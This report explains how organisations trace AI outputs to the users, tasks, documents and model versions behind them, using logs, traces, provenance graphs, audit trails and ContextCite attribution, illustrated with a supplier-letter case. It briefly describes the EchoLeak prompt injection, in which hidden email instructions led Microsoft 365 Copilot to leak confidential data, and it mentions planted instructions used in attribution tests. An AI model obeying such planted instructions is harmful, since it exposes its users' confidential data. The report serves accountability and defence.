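# Tracing AI outputs to the users, tasks and documents behind them after deployment

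## What must be connected, and who can see it

When an organisation uses an AI system, the output depends on who asked, what the task was, which documents were used and which version of the model ran. Tracing means recovering those dependencies afterwards and following an output forward to its effects. Companies do it to explain a mistake or answer an auditor. Regulators and researchers want it to learn how organisations use AI and what the effects are. Tracing is difficult for all of them because the evidence is scattered across several computer systems and usually several companies.

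### A reply to a supplier

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer buys castings from a supplier, who complains that the manufacturer paid an invoice late. A buyer in the purchasing department asks an AI assistant to draft a reply. The assistant searches the company's files, fetches the supply contract and two emails, and adds them to a language model's input, which engineers call *retrieval*. According to the draft, the contract allows sixty days for payment, so the money arrived on time. The buyer softens the opening, cuts a sentence and sends the reply. Ten weeks later, the supplier claims interest and halts deliveries. The assistant had fetched an old contract. The two firms had signed a new one in the spring with a payment term of forty-five days, but nobody had removed the old one from the folder.

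The manufacturer is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the AI system in its own work. The application developer is a software firm that built the assistant and buys access to the model from a model provider. *Provider* alone means any company that supplies a model or a service built on one. The contract and emails are *organisational content*, as are the tickets, code and database records of other departments. The assistant is an *agent* because it takes several steps and uses tools, here a file search, to complete a task.

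An investigator at the manufacturer would need to know:

- who asked for the draft, and whether that person had the authority to open the contract and to argue its terms with a supplier;
- the wording of the request, and any standing instructions that the software added to it;
- which files the search returned, in which versions, and which of them reached the model;
- whether the search could have found the new contract at all;
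- which version of the model ran, and with what settings;
- the text of the draft, and the buyer's changes to it;
- what the supplier did on reading the reply, and whether it would have done the same anyway.

The list is long because different faults can produce the same sentence about sixty days. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of such failures into system factors (choices in design and development), contextual factors (the task, tools and information available) and cognitive errors (observable flaws in how the agent handled its input, with no claim that it thinks as people do). The search index may never have taken in the new contract, which is a contextual factor. The code around the model may have shortened the documents to fit and dropped the page with the dates, which is a system factor. Or both contracts may have reached the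 model and the draft followed the wrong one, which is a cognitive error. Each fault needs a different repair. It is also possible that the draft gave the correct term and the buyer changed it, which nobody can rule out without a stored copy of the draft.

### Four links

The investigator needs to establish four connections. The *user link* connects the output to the person who asked for it and to that person's authority. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) lists tying an agent's behaviour to a user's specific choices among the uses of activity logs, which record the agent's inputs and outputs. The investigator needs to know the person's authority as well as their name, since the buyer may have been allowed to open the contract but not to interpret it to a supplier. The name can also be hard to establish, because an assistant may open files under its own account, and a user may authorise an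 agent to act continuously without human intervention, a case that *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) raises in its proposal for reporting security incidents. The request is then a standing permission, which somebody may have given months earlier.

A *workflow* is the sequence of steps that people and software take to complete a piece of work. The *workflow link* connects the output to one of those steps. The step matters because a paragraph on payment terms does little harm as a note for the buyer's own use, but a good deal of harm as a letter in the company's name. Once the investigator knows the step, she knows what should have come before and after it, such as a check by the legal department.

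The *content link* connects the output to the specific version of the organisational content behind it. In its weak form, a record shows that the software placed the old contract in the model's input. The strong form, *attribution*, is the finding that the contract contributed to the sentence about sixty days. The weak form doesn't establish the strong one, because one of the emails may also have mentioned sixty days, and the model may have taken the figure from there. An investigator can rerun the request without the contract and compare the drafts, but only with the same model version and settings, which is why Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include both. Since a model can answer the same request differently each time, one rerun would provide little evidence.

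The last link is the *outcome link*, which connects an output to what later happened inside or outside the organisation. Joining those records is called *outcome linkage*, and organisations are probably worse prepared for it than for any other link. In the survey behind *Accountability Capture* (2025), a study of record-keeping about algorithmic systems, 41% of responses reported recording information about users, 29% about employees of other organisations, and 9% about other people affected by the system's outcomes. These are self-reports, and recording a person doesn't join that record to an output, but the drop from 41% to 9% suggests that tracing tends to fail at the people affected by outcomes. Even a complete join would give only the order of events. It would not establish that the output made the supplier stop deliveries, since the supplier may have been looking for a reason to stop.

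### Logs, traces, provenance and audit trails

Four kinds of record can carry these links, and people often use their names loosely. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a *log* as a record of the events in an organisation's systems and networks. In the purchasing case, a log would hold time-stamped lines for events such as a search at 10:02, a call to the model at 10:03 and a saved draft at 10:04. If another buyer used the assistant in the same minutes, her lines would be mixed in with the first buyer's. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording software behaviour, notes that log entries need not belong to any particular request and usually lack context, such as where in the software they came from.

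A *trace* supplies that context. It collects the records of every step in one request. Each step is a *span*, with a start, an end and a parent step. The first span starts when the buyer presses the button, and the spans for the file search, the two emails and the call to the model sit beneath it. Traces and logs are both *telemetry*, data that software sends automatically to whoever monitors it. But a trace covers only the systems its builders extended it to. If the buyer copies the draft into an ordinary mail program, the trace ends at the draft and doesn't include the letter to the supplier.

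*Provenance* starts from the finished thing and works backwards. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), written for the web standards body W3C, defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, which others can use to judge its quality or reliability. The accompanying data model, W3C's *PROV-DM*, covers, among other things, when things were created and went out of use, how one thing was derived from another, and which "agents" were responsible, meaning whoever bears responsibility and not AI systems in particular. For the reply, a provenance record would run from the letter to the draft, from the draft to the old contract and the emails, and, if someone had kept it properly, from the new contract to the old one it replaced. That last connection matters most here, but a trace of the assistant's morning would miss it because the signing took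 place months earlier in another system.

An *audit trail* is meant for readers who may distrust the people who kept it. NIST's glossary gives several definitions, including a record of who accessed a system and what they did there, and a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct the events around an operation from beginning to end. For the reply, it would show who approved the new contract, who gave the assistant access to the folder and who pressed "send". The record also needs protection against unnoticed changes, or the buyer could alter it after the supplier's claim. *Beyond Predictable Paths* calls for similar protection for an agent's memory, the stored notes that some assistants carry from one task to the next, because these notes change over time and an attacker's text may disappear from them before anyone looks.

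### What older practice leaves out

This kind of tracing predates language models. Administrators have long kept system logs, which are good at showing that a server failed but poor at showing what a piece of text was for. Hospital audit logs come closer to the user link because they record who opened which patient's record and when, but they don't show whether what the doctor read changed the prescription. In the purchasing case, an equivalent log would prove that the assistant opened the old contract, which is the weak form of the content link.

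Monitoring of machine-learning models relies on aggregate statistics. A lender with a credit-scoring model, for example, checks whether applicants' data have drifted from the training data and whether the error rate is rising. In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) judge that such tools cover only a small part of what more advanced systems require. The purchasing assistant shows one reason. Its input is whatever the search returns, so it has no fixed set of fields to monitor. The service can also run fast and without technical errors while quoting a contract that is no longer in force.

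### Who holds which part

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, describe the usual division. Application developers receive the data on how people use their product. The company that hosts the model receives and processes these data too, although users and application developers often expect it to keep out of them, and it may still analyse them in anonymous form for safety or commercial reasons. The consequences appear elsewhere, in the deployer's business and among the people it deals with. In the purchasing case the division would typically look like this:

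| Party | Normally holds | Normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text sent to the model and text returned; model version | The buyer's authority; the contract's status; the edits; the supplier's reaction |
| Application developer | The request; the file search and other tool calls; its own standing instructions | The model's inner workings; anything that happened after the draft left the application |
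| Manufacturer (deployer) | Every version of the contract; access rights; sent mail; payments and deliveries | The other companies' instructions; the exact input to the model, unless the application exports it |
| Buyer | Reasons for the request and for the edits | The list of retrieved files, unless the application displays it |
| Supplier | Its own reasons for claiming interest | Often, the fact that an AI system drafted the letter |

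The standing instructions shape every reply, but hardly anyone can read all of them. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of how such instructions bias language models, observes that each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions and see only those. If the application developer had told the model to defend the customer's position firmly in disputes, the manufacturer might search its own settings for days without finding out why the draft was worded so confidently. *Position is Power* and *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) both use the term "accountability horizon" for this limit on how far along the chain one participant can see.

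Each party's limited view also affects who looks for a fault. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), companies tend to accept responsibility only for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a risk can arise from the interaction of several companies' technologies, rather than from any one component, and stay hidden until a customer uses the system. The letter resulted from combining two reasonable products, a search tool that ranks files by similarity to the question and a folder that keeps old contracts for the record. The same paper proposes that the organisation using the system keep the main responsibility, and that regulators also consider what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented. That seems fair, but regulators would need records that the parties hold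 separately.

A party that saw a record may since have deleted it. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. They also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. In the purchasing case, the claim arrived after ten weeks, so a model provider with a 30-day rule would already have deleted its copy. The investigator would then depend on whatever the application developer or the manufacturer had kept.

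EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what outsiders miss. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Working from public information, Ezell and colleagues could establish that the software around the model had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a request from the user or had recognised the difference and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the activity logs, the model's reasoning traces and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

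A deployer can avoid part of this division by running a model with openly available weights on its own machines, so that it holds the prompts, tool calls, documents and records of consequences itself. The contract archive, mail server and payment ledger would still be separate systems with no common identifier for "the reply to the castings supplier". Keeping all the records in one company can also expose other organisations' information. A supplier, for example, may not want its prices in a software firm's logs. *Accountability Capture* warns that records kept for accountability can give companies a view into other organisations' business, and cites Amazon's use of sales records from its marketplace to find profitable products and launch competitors to them.

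### Three classes of monitoring information

Stein and colleagues divide what anyone can learn about AI in use into three classes, which Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, adopt:

- *Integration and usage information* covers where and how organisations build models into their products and work. In the example, it is the fact that a manufacturer uses this model, through this assistant, in purchasing.
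- *Application usage information* covers what happens when people use the product: the buyer's request, the file search, the draft.
- *Impact and incident information* covers the effects, here the claim for interest and the halted deliveries.

Stein and colleagues expect the model's host to supply most of the first class and the application developer most of the second, while the third comes mainly from observing the world. They argue that the classes are far more useful when connected. They point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which links a drug's effects across the population to the observations of individual doctors, and can then add a warning label or take the drug off the market.

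However, they write for governments, and much of the data they suggest collecting is totals, such as the volume of model use by sector or the number of refused requests. These totals could show that purchasing departments rely heavily on one model, but not that a particular letter was based on an old contract.

The evidence in each class is poor even for the broader purpose. Ziosi and colleagues find that integration data is limited and often pieced together from voluntary reports, surveys and public registers. They also find that companies collect application data inconsistently and rarely follow a common standard. They describe incident databases as dependent on volunteers and unable to work together. They list collecting all three kinds of data systematically and linking them as an open problem.

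## How a record ties an output to a user, a task and a document

The evidence about the sixty-day letter is spread across several systems, and an investigator can connect it only if the records have some information in common. Within a chain of programs, engineers supply an identifier that travels with the request. Outside that chain, they also need document versions, approvals and ticket numbers.

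### Passing the identifier along

When the buyer presses the button, the assistant generates a long random number, the trace identifier, and opens the first span, which has its own shorter identifier. Before calling the file search, it opens a second span with the same trace identifier and records the first span as its parent. The call to the search program carries the trace identifier and the second span's identifier in a header, a line of metadata sent ahead of the request's contents. The search program copies the trace identifier into its own spans, records the second span as their parent, and passes the trace identifier and its own span identifier to any program it calls.

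Each program needs to record only which program called it. The programs send their spans separately to a central store, which groups them by trace identifier and rebuilds the tree from the parent entries. The W3C Trace Context standard sets the format of the header so that programs from different makers can read it. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry's draft rules for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, also provide for passing on W3C Trace Context. A trace can then continue from the agent into another firm's tool, although Wang cautions that not every MCP implementation passes on the context yet.

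If one program fails to pass the header on, the next one starts a new trace. The investigator then finds the user's request in one trace and the resulting search in another, which doesn't identify the user.

### Where the chain breaks

Queues are a common cause of lost identifiers. Suppose the assistant puts the buyer's request in a queue, and another program picks it up a minute later. The web request that carried the header is over by then, so the identifier survives only if a developer copied it into the queued message. Batches are harder to trace. If a program looks up files for twenty requests at once, that step has twenty callers, but a span can have only one parent. OpenTelemetry lets developers link one span to several others for such cases, but they have to remember to add the links.

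Handovers between people break the chain too. The buyer might ask a colleague in the legal department to finish the reply. The colleague opens her own session, which starts its own trace, and the two traces may share only a ticket number. If both people work in the same chat thread, a conversation identifier can join the traces. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* calls for this identifier whenever the recording software has it readily available.

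When the model provider is another company, it can ignore the header, and in any case it keeps its own spans in its own store. The manufacturer gets back a response identifier, which OpenTelemetry recommends recording. The manufacturer can use this identifier to ask the provider about that response, if the provider hasn't deleted the response.

Copying and pasting the text drops the identifier, so an investigator can't use the identifier to trace the letter but can still compare the letter with stored drafts. The comparison works well if the buyer changed two sentences, but badly if she rewrote the whole letter or if the department's letters all share the same stock phrases.

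Some companies route all their model traffic through one program, called a gateway, and record it there. Wang, whose employer TrueFoundry sells a gateway, warns that a gateway doesn't produce a complete trace of an agent, because searches and other steps inside the application don't pass through it. In the purchasing case, the gateway could record the old contract's text being sent to the model, but not the search that selected the contract.

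### What the OpenTelemetry conventions record

Even with a shared identifier, two programs can use different names for the same fact. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI list agreed names and rules for when to fill them in. For a call to a model, only two fields are required in every case, the kind of operation and the provider. Even the provider field is a best guess, because some platforms offer other companies' models through the same interface. The conventions also define two fields for the model, one for the name the application requested and one for the name of the model that generated the response. In OpenTelemetry's example, the application requests "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" generates the response. An investigator who wants to rerun the request needs the second name.

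Agents have their own list in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. Together, the two documents cover the following:

| Span | Required or recommended, where available | Only if the developer switches it on | No dedicated field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider; model requested and model that answered; settings; response identifier; amount of text in and out | Standing instructions; input; output | The user |
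| Agent | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation; data source | Standing instructions; input | The person who authorised the agent |
| Tool call | Tool's name and type; call identifier | What the agent sent to the tool; what came back | The user |
| Retrieval | Data source | Search text; list of documents | Document version |

The two right-hand columns contain the fields that matter most to the investigator. Under the conventions, each entry in the document list should contain at least an identifier and a relevance score. If the manufacturer's file system keeps the same identifier when somebody replaces a file, the investigator can't tell the old contract from the new one in the list. Separate identifiers would distinguish the contracts but wouldn't show that one replaced the other. Developers can add a version number or, better, a hash of the file, which is a short value computed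 from the file's contents that changes when the contents change.

The list also leaves out the files that the search passed over. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) argues that a record of step B following step A can't explain why B ran instead of C. To explain that, a record must at least identify the model version, the input, the rule or threshold and the branch taken. For a file search, this would mean recording which files were available, how the program ranked them and where it cut off the list.

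The names are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and the retrieval span was added only in version 1.40. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing recording software that uses version 1.36 or earlier not to switch by default. Two applications in the same company can therefore use different names for the same fact, and a search for one name will miss the other application's records without producing an error.

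In spring 2026 OpenTelemetry still labelled the conventions "Development". It moved them to a separate repository in June, and on 21 August Wang found the label unchanged and no official release in the new repository. A company that adopts the conventions now should store the version number with each record. Someone will also have to map each agent framework's operations to the conventions, test the mapping and, as OpenTelemetry (2026) notes, maintain it as the framework changes.

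### Why the text is missing, and where to put it

By default, software that follows the conventions doesn't record standing instructions, prompts or outputs. OpenTelemetry considers such text sensitive and often large, and cites storage costs, regulation and the need for different access rules for operational data and user data. For example, an engineer monitoring response times needs to know that the search took four seconds but doesn't need to see the supplier's prices. In a default trace of the castings letter, an investigator would therefore find times, a model name and a count of text units, but nothing about sixty days.

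A developer can put the model's instructions, input and output directly on the span, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for test environments. For production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and recording a reference. The recording software passes the text and the span to a function written by the developer, which uploads the text to a protected store and writes its address on the span. The function can also remove names or prices first, and any text that then goes on the span should be the altered version. An investigator may therefore read something slightly different from what the model received.

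OpenTelemetry's conventions still have only a "TODO" where they should specify how to write the reference, so one vendor's tool may be unable to follow a reference that another vendor's software wrote. The conventions also allow recording software to shorten long messages. This usually does little harm, but it would prevent an investigator from finding out whether the page with the payment term reached the model.

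The two stores may also have different deletion dates. If the text is deleted after a month and the span after a year, the span's address will point to missing text for eleven months. Storing a hash of the text on the span would let the investigator check whether a copy the application developer later produces matches the original. The hash can't be used to restore the text.

### Walking backwards through a provenance graph

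To work back from the letter itself, the investigator needs a provenance record. The W3C's PROV standard defines three main classes for such records. An *entity* is a thing, such as a contract or a draft. An *activity* is a process that uses or produces entities, and an *agent* is the person or software responsible for an activity. Named relations connect them. An activity "used" an entity, an entity "was generated by" an activity, and an activity "was associated with" an agent.

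Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, add classes for AI systems. The AI agent becomes a kind of PROV agent. Running a tool and calling a model become activities, and the prompt, the response and the model, with its name and settings, become entities. The aim is to put them in the same graph as the ordinary steps of a workflow, because agent software that records prompts and responses usually keeps them apart from everything else. For the letter, a query would run like this:

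1. Editing by the buyer generated the letter, and that activity used the draft.
2. The assistant's drafting step generated the draft, using the response from a call to the model.
3. The call used a prompt.
4. An earlier step had assembled the prompt from the standing instructions, the buyer's request, two emails and version 1 of the contract.
5. Version 2 of the contract is a revision of version 1.

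Unlike the others, the last step goes from an older item to a newer one, and it works only if the contract archive recorded the revision. *Workflow as Knowledge*, by Quinto, Rozzi and Zanitti (2026), proposes a "supersession link" for such cases and a "context snapshot" of the material available to the model at each step. It also separates exact calculations from a model's judgements. Anyone can repeat a calculation, such as the number of days between invoice and payment, but checking a judgement, such as which contract term applied, requires the snapshot. The paper is a conceptual proposal that leaves implementation and testing to future work.

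Souza and colleagues demonstrated working PROV-AGENT software at Oak Ridge National Laboratory on a simulated metal 3D printing workflow. The printer builds a part layer by layer. A physics model predicts how different settings would affect the next layers, a scoring routine rates the settings, and an agent prompts GPT-4o to choose among them. Each choice feeds into the next, so one bad answer can spoil many layers. The five example queries include tracing a choice back to the first sensor data, finding the prompt behind a surprising choice, and tracing faulty data forward to everything it affected. The manufacturer would need that last query as soon as the supplier's claim arrived, to find every other letter based on the old contract.

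The evaluation, which Souza and colleagues call preliminary, shows that the graph can answer such queries. It doesn't measure how often links are missing or whether investigators work faster with the graph. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was also still under development. Developers have to mark each tool in the code and wrap each call to a model, so any tool they forget to mark leaves a gap in the graph. One example query retrieves the model's response as the reasoning behind a choice, but that explanation may not describe what determined the choice. Similarly, "used" establishes only the weak form of the content link.

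### Adding approvals and protecting the record

Traces and graphs of this kind mostly record what software did. They usually omit the decision to let the assistant read the castings folder and any conditions on that decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) puts such decisions in the same chronological record as the technical events. An *approval* authorises, for example, a dataset or a model version. A *waiver* permits an exception to a standard control for a limited time or purpose. An *attestation* is a formal statement, for example about licensing. Each of these entries records who made the decision, why, what it covers and any conditions.

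In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version was running that day, which prompt templates it used, which customers it served and who approved it. In many organisations, they would have to piece this together from configuration files, testing tools and email threads. With the audit trail, they would filter one list by date and chatbot identifier.

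The design works better for questions about a system than for questions about one letter. Every entry has fields for the time, the actor, the type of event, the model, the dataset and the deployment, but none for the task or for an individual document. Those would go in a free-form "details" field, where each organisation can choose its own names for them, so the problem of inconsistent names returns.

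Ojewale and colleagues suggest linking records at different companies with signed pointers. A company publishes a reference to an entry in its own trail, with a few harmless fields such as a model version or a hash, and keeps the rest confidential. This could help with the standing instructions that the manufacturer can't read. If the application developer had published a hash of the instructions in force on the day of the letter, it couldn't later pass off a more favorable version as the original.

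A hash chain protects the entries against unnoticed changes. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own contents and from the hash of the entry before it:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)`

Here `e_i` is the entry, `||` joins two pieces of data end to end, and `H` is a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. The software that Ojewale and colleagues published uses the standard function SHA-256, with the fixed word "GENESIS" as the previous hash for the first entry. If the buyer later alters entry 5, its contents no longer match `h_5`. If she recalculates `h_5`, then `h_6` is wrong, and so on to the end of the file. A checking program recalculates the whole chain and reports the first mismatch.

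However, someone who controls the whole file can recalculate every hash from entry 5 onwards and leave a consistent chain. They can also delete the last ten entries, since the shorter chain is still valid. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or cut short the trail, but this is true only if an outsider holds a recent hash or if signatures prevent the rewriting. They mention outside time-stamping and signatures as ways to strengthen the design. A company that expects a dispute should probably treat one of them as essential, for example by sending the latest hash to an outside party every night.

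Even a well-secured chain protects an entry only after it is written. If the assistant recorded the wrong contract version at 10:02, the chain preserves the mistake. If the assistant ran a second search and did not record it, the chain shows no gap, because it links only the entries it received. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. They also leave the question of how auditors would use such trails in practice to future research.

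### Eight records for one letter

In the purchasing case, a careful manufacturer and application developer might together have kept these records. All the details are invented.

| | When and where | Main fields | Connection to other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 April, contract archive | Head of purchasing approves contract C-118, version 2, with payment in 45 days | Replaces version 1 |
| 2 | 4 May, audit trail | IT manager lets the assistant read the castings folder, on condition that the legal department checks any letter that interprets a contract | Deployment P-3 |
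| 3 | 9 June, 10:01, assistant | Request from user 27, whose role is buyer | Trace 7f3a, span 1, no parent; deployment P-3; ticket 5521 |
| 4 | 10:02, file search | Search text; index of 8 June; three results with scores and hashes: C-118 version 1 and emails E-61 and E-64 | Trace 7f3a, span 2, parent 1 |
| 5 | 10:03, call to the model | Model requested and exact version that answered; settings; version 12 of the standing instructions; address and hash of the full input and output | Trace 7f3a, span 3, parent 1; response R-88 |
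| 6 | 10:04, assistant | Text and hash of draft D-901 | Trace 7f3a; response R-88 |
| 7 | 10:31, mail server | Sender, recipient and text of letter M-410 | Ticket 5521; text similar to D-901 |
| 8 | 18 August, case file | Supplier claims interest and halts deliveries | Quotes letter M-410 |

The investigator can begin with user 27, the buyer, whose role allowed her to open the contract. Under record 2, she could argue its terms only with a check by the legal department. There is no record of a check. Perhaps nobody made one, or a lawyer approved the letter by telephone, so the investigator has to ask.

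Record 5 leads to the full input, which contains the buyer's wording, the standing instructions and the old contract's payment clause. That input shows which of the files in record 4 reached the model, which the search results alone can't show. If the application developer keeps its instructions confidential, the manufacturer has only their version number and must ask for the text. Record 5 also gives the model version and settings for a rerun, which is possible only if the provider still offers that version.

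To find out whether the search could have found the new contract, the investigator needs the list of files in the index of 8 June. In this example, the list includes version 1 but not version 2, which was in the contract archive, outside the folder the assistant could read. So the problem was the information available to the assistant, and the fix is to connect the archive or remove old contracts from the folder.

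Comparing records 6 and 7 shows that the buyer softened the opening and cut a sentence, but the sixty days were already in the draft. The link between these two records is the weakest in the set because it depends on a ticket number and similar wording. Record 8 quotes the letter, so the supplier had read it, but no record can show whether deliveries would have stopped anyway.

If the manufacturer installed standard recording software with its default settings, records 3 to 5 would lack the user, the ticket, the search text, the file list and all the model's input and output text. The software would not produce records 1, 2, 7 and 8, which come from other systems.

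### Keeping one task in ten

Detailed records of every task take up a lot of space, so many companies keep only a sample. The sampling method affects how many tasks keep a complete trace. Suppose a task has ten steps, each recorded as one span, and each program independently keeps 10% of its spans. The chance that all ten spans survive is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so a million tasks would almost certainly leave no complete trace. If the first program instead decides once for the whole task and passes its decision along in the header, 10% of tasks keep a complete trace, or about 100,000 in a million. Both methods store the same number of spans on average.

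A 10% sample of whole tasks is enough to find recurrent faults. A fault that affects one task in 10,000 occurs about 100 times in a million tasks, and the company keeps about 10 of those traces, which is probably enough to notice a pattern. The same sample is poor for tracing the castings letter, because there was only one letter and there is a 90% chance that its trace wasn't kept.

Some systems wait until a task ends and then keep the traces with errors or long delays. That wouldn't have kept the letter's trace either, because the assistant ran quickly and without errors, and nobody knew of a problem until August. A better rule for this case would keep the traces of every task that produces a letter to an outsider and a tenth of the rest. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that software should fill in when a model call's span begins, so that sampling rules can use them: the operation, the provider,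 the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of these identifies a letter to a supplier, so the developer would have to add a field for the type of task.

Sampling can also separate the text from its trace. OpenTelemetry recommends calling the function that stores text whether or not the span is in the sample. So a company could keep the full prompt, including the old contract, but discard the span that links it to a request. The function receives both the span and the text, so a developer can preserve the link by storing the trace identifier with the text.

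### Recording without the application's help

For all these methods, developers have to add recording to their software. A deployer that runs an agent on its own machines can also observe it from the operating system. A program must go through the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, and a monitoring tool can record those requests without any change to the agent. In the purchasing case, the tool might record that the assistant's process opened the file with the old contract at 10:02 and sent data to the model provider's address a minute later.

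A careless developer cannot easily leave such a record incomplete, but it contains little about the meaning of the activity it records. Encryption hides the text on the network, so a tool that needs the prompt has to read it inside the computer, before encryption or after decryption. If one process serves thirty buyers at once, the tool may not be able to identify whose request caused the process to open the file. Most importantly, the tool works only on machines that the deployer controls. When the assistant runs on the application developer's servers, the manufacturer's monitoring tool detects a browser exchanging encrypted data with a website.

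Software departments can also attach a record to the finished work. Version-control systems store who submitted each line of code and when, but that person is usually the programmer, even if an AI system wrote the line. When AI-written code is inserted, the code editor can record the file, the range of lines, the model and a reference to the conversation. If a line causes a failure a year later, an engineer can use this record to find the request that produced it.

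These marks become less reliable as people edit the code. Line numbers shift when somebody inserts code above, and a formatting program may rewrite the whole file. If a programmer replaces half of a line, someone has to decide whether the AI system still counts as its author. Matching the marks to the code's contents helps with shifting line numbers but doesn't settle who wrote a half-rewritten line. If the programmer copied the code from a chat window in a browser, the editor records only that someone pasted it.

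## Controlled tests: finding the document or step behind an output

The records in the purchasing case establish only that the old contract's payment clause reached the model, which is the weak form of the content link. The sentence about sixty days may have come from one of the emails or, since sixty days is a common payment term, from patterns in the model's training data. To find out, researchers change the input and measure the effect on the output.

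### Retrieved, consistent and causal

An investigator can make three different claims about a document. The first is that the software *retrieved* it and placed it in the model's input. The second is that the output is *consistent* with it, meaning the document supports the statement being checked. The third is that the document was a *cause* of the output, which would have been different, or less likely, without it. A log can establish retrieval, and anyone with the document and the output can check consistency. A log can't establish causation, because that requires a comparison with a run without the document, which never took place.

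*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls a source "corroborative" if it supports a statement and "contributive" if it led the model to produce the statement. A source can be one without the other. Suppose the contract allowed sixty days only for orders above a certain value, and the draft left out that condition. The contract would have contributed to the sentence without supporting it, and an investigator who looked only for supporting text might rule it out. An email that gave the same term as the draft but did not influence it would be only corroborative.

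The distinction affects citations, which many assistants attach to their answers. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from retrieved documents. It defines a citation as *faithful* if the document was in the model's input, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In the paper's example of *post-rationalisation*, a model answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a retrieved page that agrees. The citation is correct, but it doesn't identify where the answer came from. *ProvenAI* (2026) accordingly scores three things separately: whether the answer is right, whether the cited titles match the expected ones, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

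### Attribution by removal

ContextCite estimates the causal effect of each part of an input by leaving parts out. For the castings letter, the procedure would be:

1. Divide the contract and the emails into parts, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection. Each part has a 50% chance of staying in.
3. Give the model the shortened input and compute how probable the original sentence about sixty days would be as its output.
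4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 32 times.
5. Fit a formula that predicts the results from the parts present. The weight of each part in the formula is its score.

Step 3 calculates the probability of a sentence instead of generating a new draft, because a single rerun may produce a different draft by chance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the probability of the sentence.

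The formula is a plain sum:

`log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w_1 v_1 + … + w_d v_d`

Here `p` is the probability of the original sentence, `v_i` is 1 if part `i` stayed in and 0 if not, `w_i` is the weight of that part, and `b` is a constant. The left side is the log odds, which suit a sum better than probabilities because they have no upper or lower limit. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works because a sentence usually depends on only a few parts of the input. The number of runs needed rises in proportion to the number of parts that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of parts. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 runs were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

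The ContextCite paper tested its method mainly on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. The test removed the sentences that each attribution method scored highest and measured how far the probability of the original statement fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or outperformed every alternative tested. One alternative was similarity between the source and the output, which is roughly what a person looks for when comparing them by eye. Another used the model's attention weights, internal numbers that govern how strongly each token draws on the others. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama but did poorly on Phi-3, so it isn't a dependable substitute.

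Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid malicious instructions in the input, much like the email in the EchoLeak case. They write that ContextCite ranked the hidden text first more than 95% of the time, but their detailed results include rates of 90% and 85% for two types of attack on Phi-3-mini, compared with 98.8% for one type on Llama.

The method takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the original response. That may be tolerable, since the runs can go in parallel and a company could reserve them for disputed outputs. Getting the probabilities may be harder. An investigator can compute them for a model with openly available weights, but a commercial provider may not supply them for a text the investigator chooses. The method can also miss indirect influence. For example, the draft's claim that the money arrived on time follows from the sentence before it. Step 3 keeps that sentence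 in place, so ContextCite might find no source for the claim.

### When two documents contain the same fact

Suppose the input consists of the old contract, an email that repeats its payment term and an email about delivery dates. The model gives the sentence about sixty days a probability of 0.90 if it has the contract, the first email or both, and 0.10 if it has neither. The delivery email makes no difference. (The numbers are invented.)

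| Documents left in, with or without the delivery email | Probability | Log odds | Formula's estimate of the log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and first email | 0.90 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Contract only | 0.90 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| First email only | 0.90 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.2 | −1.1 |

Removing any one of the three documents changes nothing, so each scores zero, and an investigator might conclude that none of them had any influence. But removing the contract and the first email together lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.10.

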